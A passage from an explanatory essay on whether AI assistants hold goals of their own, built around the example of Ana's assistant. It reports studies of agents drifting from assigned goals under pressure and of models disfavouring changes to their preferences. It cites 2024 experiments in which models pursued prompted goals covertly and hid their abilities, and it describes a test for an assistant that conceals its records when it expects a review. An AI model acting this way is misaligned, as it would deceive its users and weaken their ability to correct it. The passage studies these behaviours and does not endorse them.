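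The task a model is given also affects its choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked some questions plainly and placed others inside a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models' ranking of values stayed broadly the same across tasks, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. A model that gave up ten of one thing for one of another in a plain question might give up four, or twenty-five, in a news article. When comparing countries, all five models leaned more towards the Global South in video scripts and towards the Global North in plain questions. Changing the task had a far larger effect than rewording the question.

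Smaller choices may be even less stable. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half the questions in an emoji-prediction test when researchers asked each question five times with the same settings. Choosing an emoji is very different from valuing a life, but it is fairly similar to choosing between two decent hotels. Asking the model what it values won't settle much either. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies in which models' stated values differed from their choices.

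These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Large models seem to have a stable broad ordering of outcomes, but their finer preferences vary with the task and the wording. So where Ana's record doesn't show what she wants, the model's preferences will probably fill the gap, and they may differ between booking a hotel and drafting a travel plan. Ana didn't choose this influence, but it falls short of a separate agenda, which would have to stay the same from one task to another.

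### Agents that drift from the goals they were given

If a model has leanings of its own, it may slide towards them during a long job. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over the simulated quarters, it received news stories and emails from colleagues and investors that favoured the opposite goal, although none told it to change goals.

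The drift score compares φ, the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal, with and without this pressure:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \varphi_{\text{baseline}} - \varphi_{\text{pressure}})$$

When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. A score of 0.93 means that a profit-seeking agent that would have put its whole budget into profitable stocks without the pressure put in only 7%. A firmer prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) in the hardest setting.

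The models drifted both ways, so they weren't simply returning to a favourite goal. But they gave up profit more readily than emissions cuts, which suggests that their own leanings played a part. The drift may also have been partly reasonable, because investors' emails are evidence of what a fund's owners want, and an agent that serves its principal's current wishes should give them some weight. Any such change counts as a failure in the experiment because the prompt had fixed the goal. Ana's assistant would face the same problem with an email from her employer, and a worse one with an email from a hotel.

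In another version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a step towards cutting emissions, then return to its main goal. All the agents drifted more when the temporary phase lasted longer. Arike and colleagues link this to *intrinsification*, in which a system comes to treat a means as a permanent end. Ana might tell her assistant to book the cheapest hotels until she has saved the deposit for a flat. If it was still booking them a year after she moved in, her temporary instruction would have become something much like a goal, and one she could hardly call her own.

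Arike and colleagues also found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the agent's history got longer. An agent that copies its own past behaviour may not be pursuing a new goal. The four models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the newest systems. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that builds on the same code, still concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals.

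### Correction, absence and protection

Following the record isn't enough to make a goal the assistant's own, because a mail filter also follows its record. Three more tests concern how firmly the system holds on to what it has stored.

**Correction.** Ana edits or deletes the note, and the engineer checks whether the bookings change and stay changed. Current products let users edit or delete such notes, although TIME found that a preference deleted from Muse can survive in an older message. Mazeika and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about models themselves. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model valued those futures. Larger models disfavoured reversals of their strongest preferences more. But the models were only answering questions about imagined futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results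 don't show models actively resisting change. The questions also concerned the models' own values, and a model may be indifferent to edits in a file about Ana.

A thermostat keeps working when the house is empty, so an assistant that keeps acting while Ana is away gives only weak evidence that its goals are its own. A better test is how its behavior changes as her silence grows. If she is ill for two months and answers nothing, an assistant that serves her current wishes should become less sure of them and do less. One that pursues the record of her past wishes will keep buying tickets. Arike and colleagues' best agent shows that a model can hold to a goal for a long time without reminders, but their simulation never gave it a reason to think that nobody wanted the goal any more.

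**Protection.** The engineer tells the assistant in half the trials that Ana will review its notes on Friday, and in the other half that she won't. If it copies the note elsewhere or describes its bookings less openly when it expects a review, it is acting to protect the record. This fits the causal definition, since the assistant would be adapting to a change in whether its stored preference survives. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a person can override a machine's decisions and the machine's best policy depends on how the overrides work. There seems to be no published evidence of a personal assistant protecting a user's preferences from the user. The nearest evidence is from 2024 experiments, cited by Arike and colleagues, in which models given a strong goal in their prompt pursued it covertly and hid their abilities. That goal came from the researchers, so a model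 can apparently defend a goal that somebody else gave it.

| | Accepts correction | Carries on in the person's absence | Protects the stored goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, from anyone who turns the dial | Yes | No |
| Employee | Usually, or he resigns | For a while | Against colleagues, perhaps, but not against his employer |
| Trustee | Only as the terms or a court allow | Yes, even after the person's death | Yes, it is his duty |
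| Ana's assistant | Yes, if she notices the entry | Yes, if it is proactive | No sign of it so far |

The trustee holds to the stored goal more firmly than the others, but it still isn't his, so these tests can't prove ownership. They measure how independent a system has become of the person it works for. In a trust, that independence is deliberate. Someone wrote the terms to bind the trustee, and a court can remove him if he abuses his position. An assistant that behaved like a trustee based on a program's summary of a remark about a knee would have the same independence without either safeguard.

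### A dispute about a word?

A sceptic can say that this question is only about how to use the word "goal". According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers can't measure goal-directedness objectively, whether they watch a system's behaviour or search its internal states. Kenton and colleagues concede part of this, since their procedure labels variables as decisions or goals only relative to the variables that the researcher includes. If an engineer leaves Ana's satisfaction out of the model, the procedure will label the train ticket as the thing the assistant wants for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues' score likewise measures only the evidence from a chosen set of variables, so a low score may only mean that someone measured the wrong variables.

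The sceptic is right that two people could agree on everything the trustee will do and still disagree about whether the goal is "his", and that no experiment would settle the question. She may also be right that there is no single correct list of variables.

But an engineer who refuses to talk about goals can still use these tests to predict whether Ana will get a train ticket after she has decided to fly, whether deleting the note will stop the booking, and whether the tickets will keep coming while she is in hospital. An assistant that follows the note will behave differently in these cases from one that follows her wishes, so the charges on her company card will differ. If the assistant books according to the note, the vendor should show Ana the note and have the assistant confirm it with her more often. If it follows neither the note nor her wishes, correcting the note won't help, and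 someone has to look at the model or the vendor's instructions.
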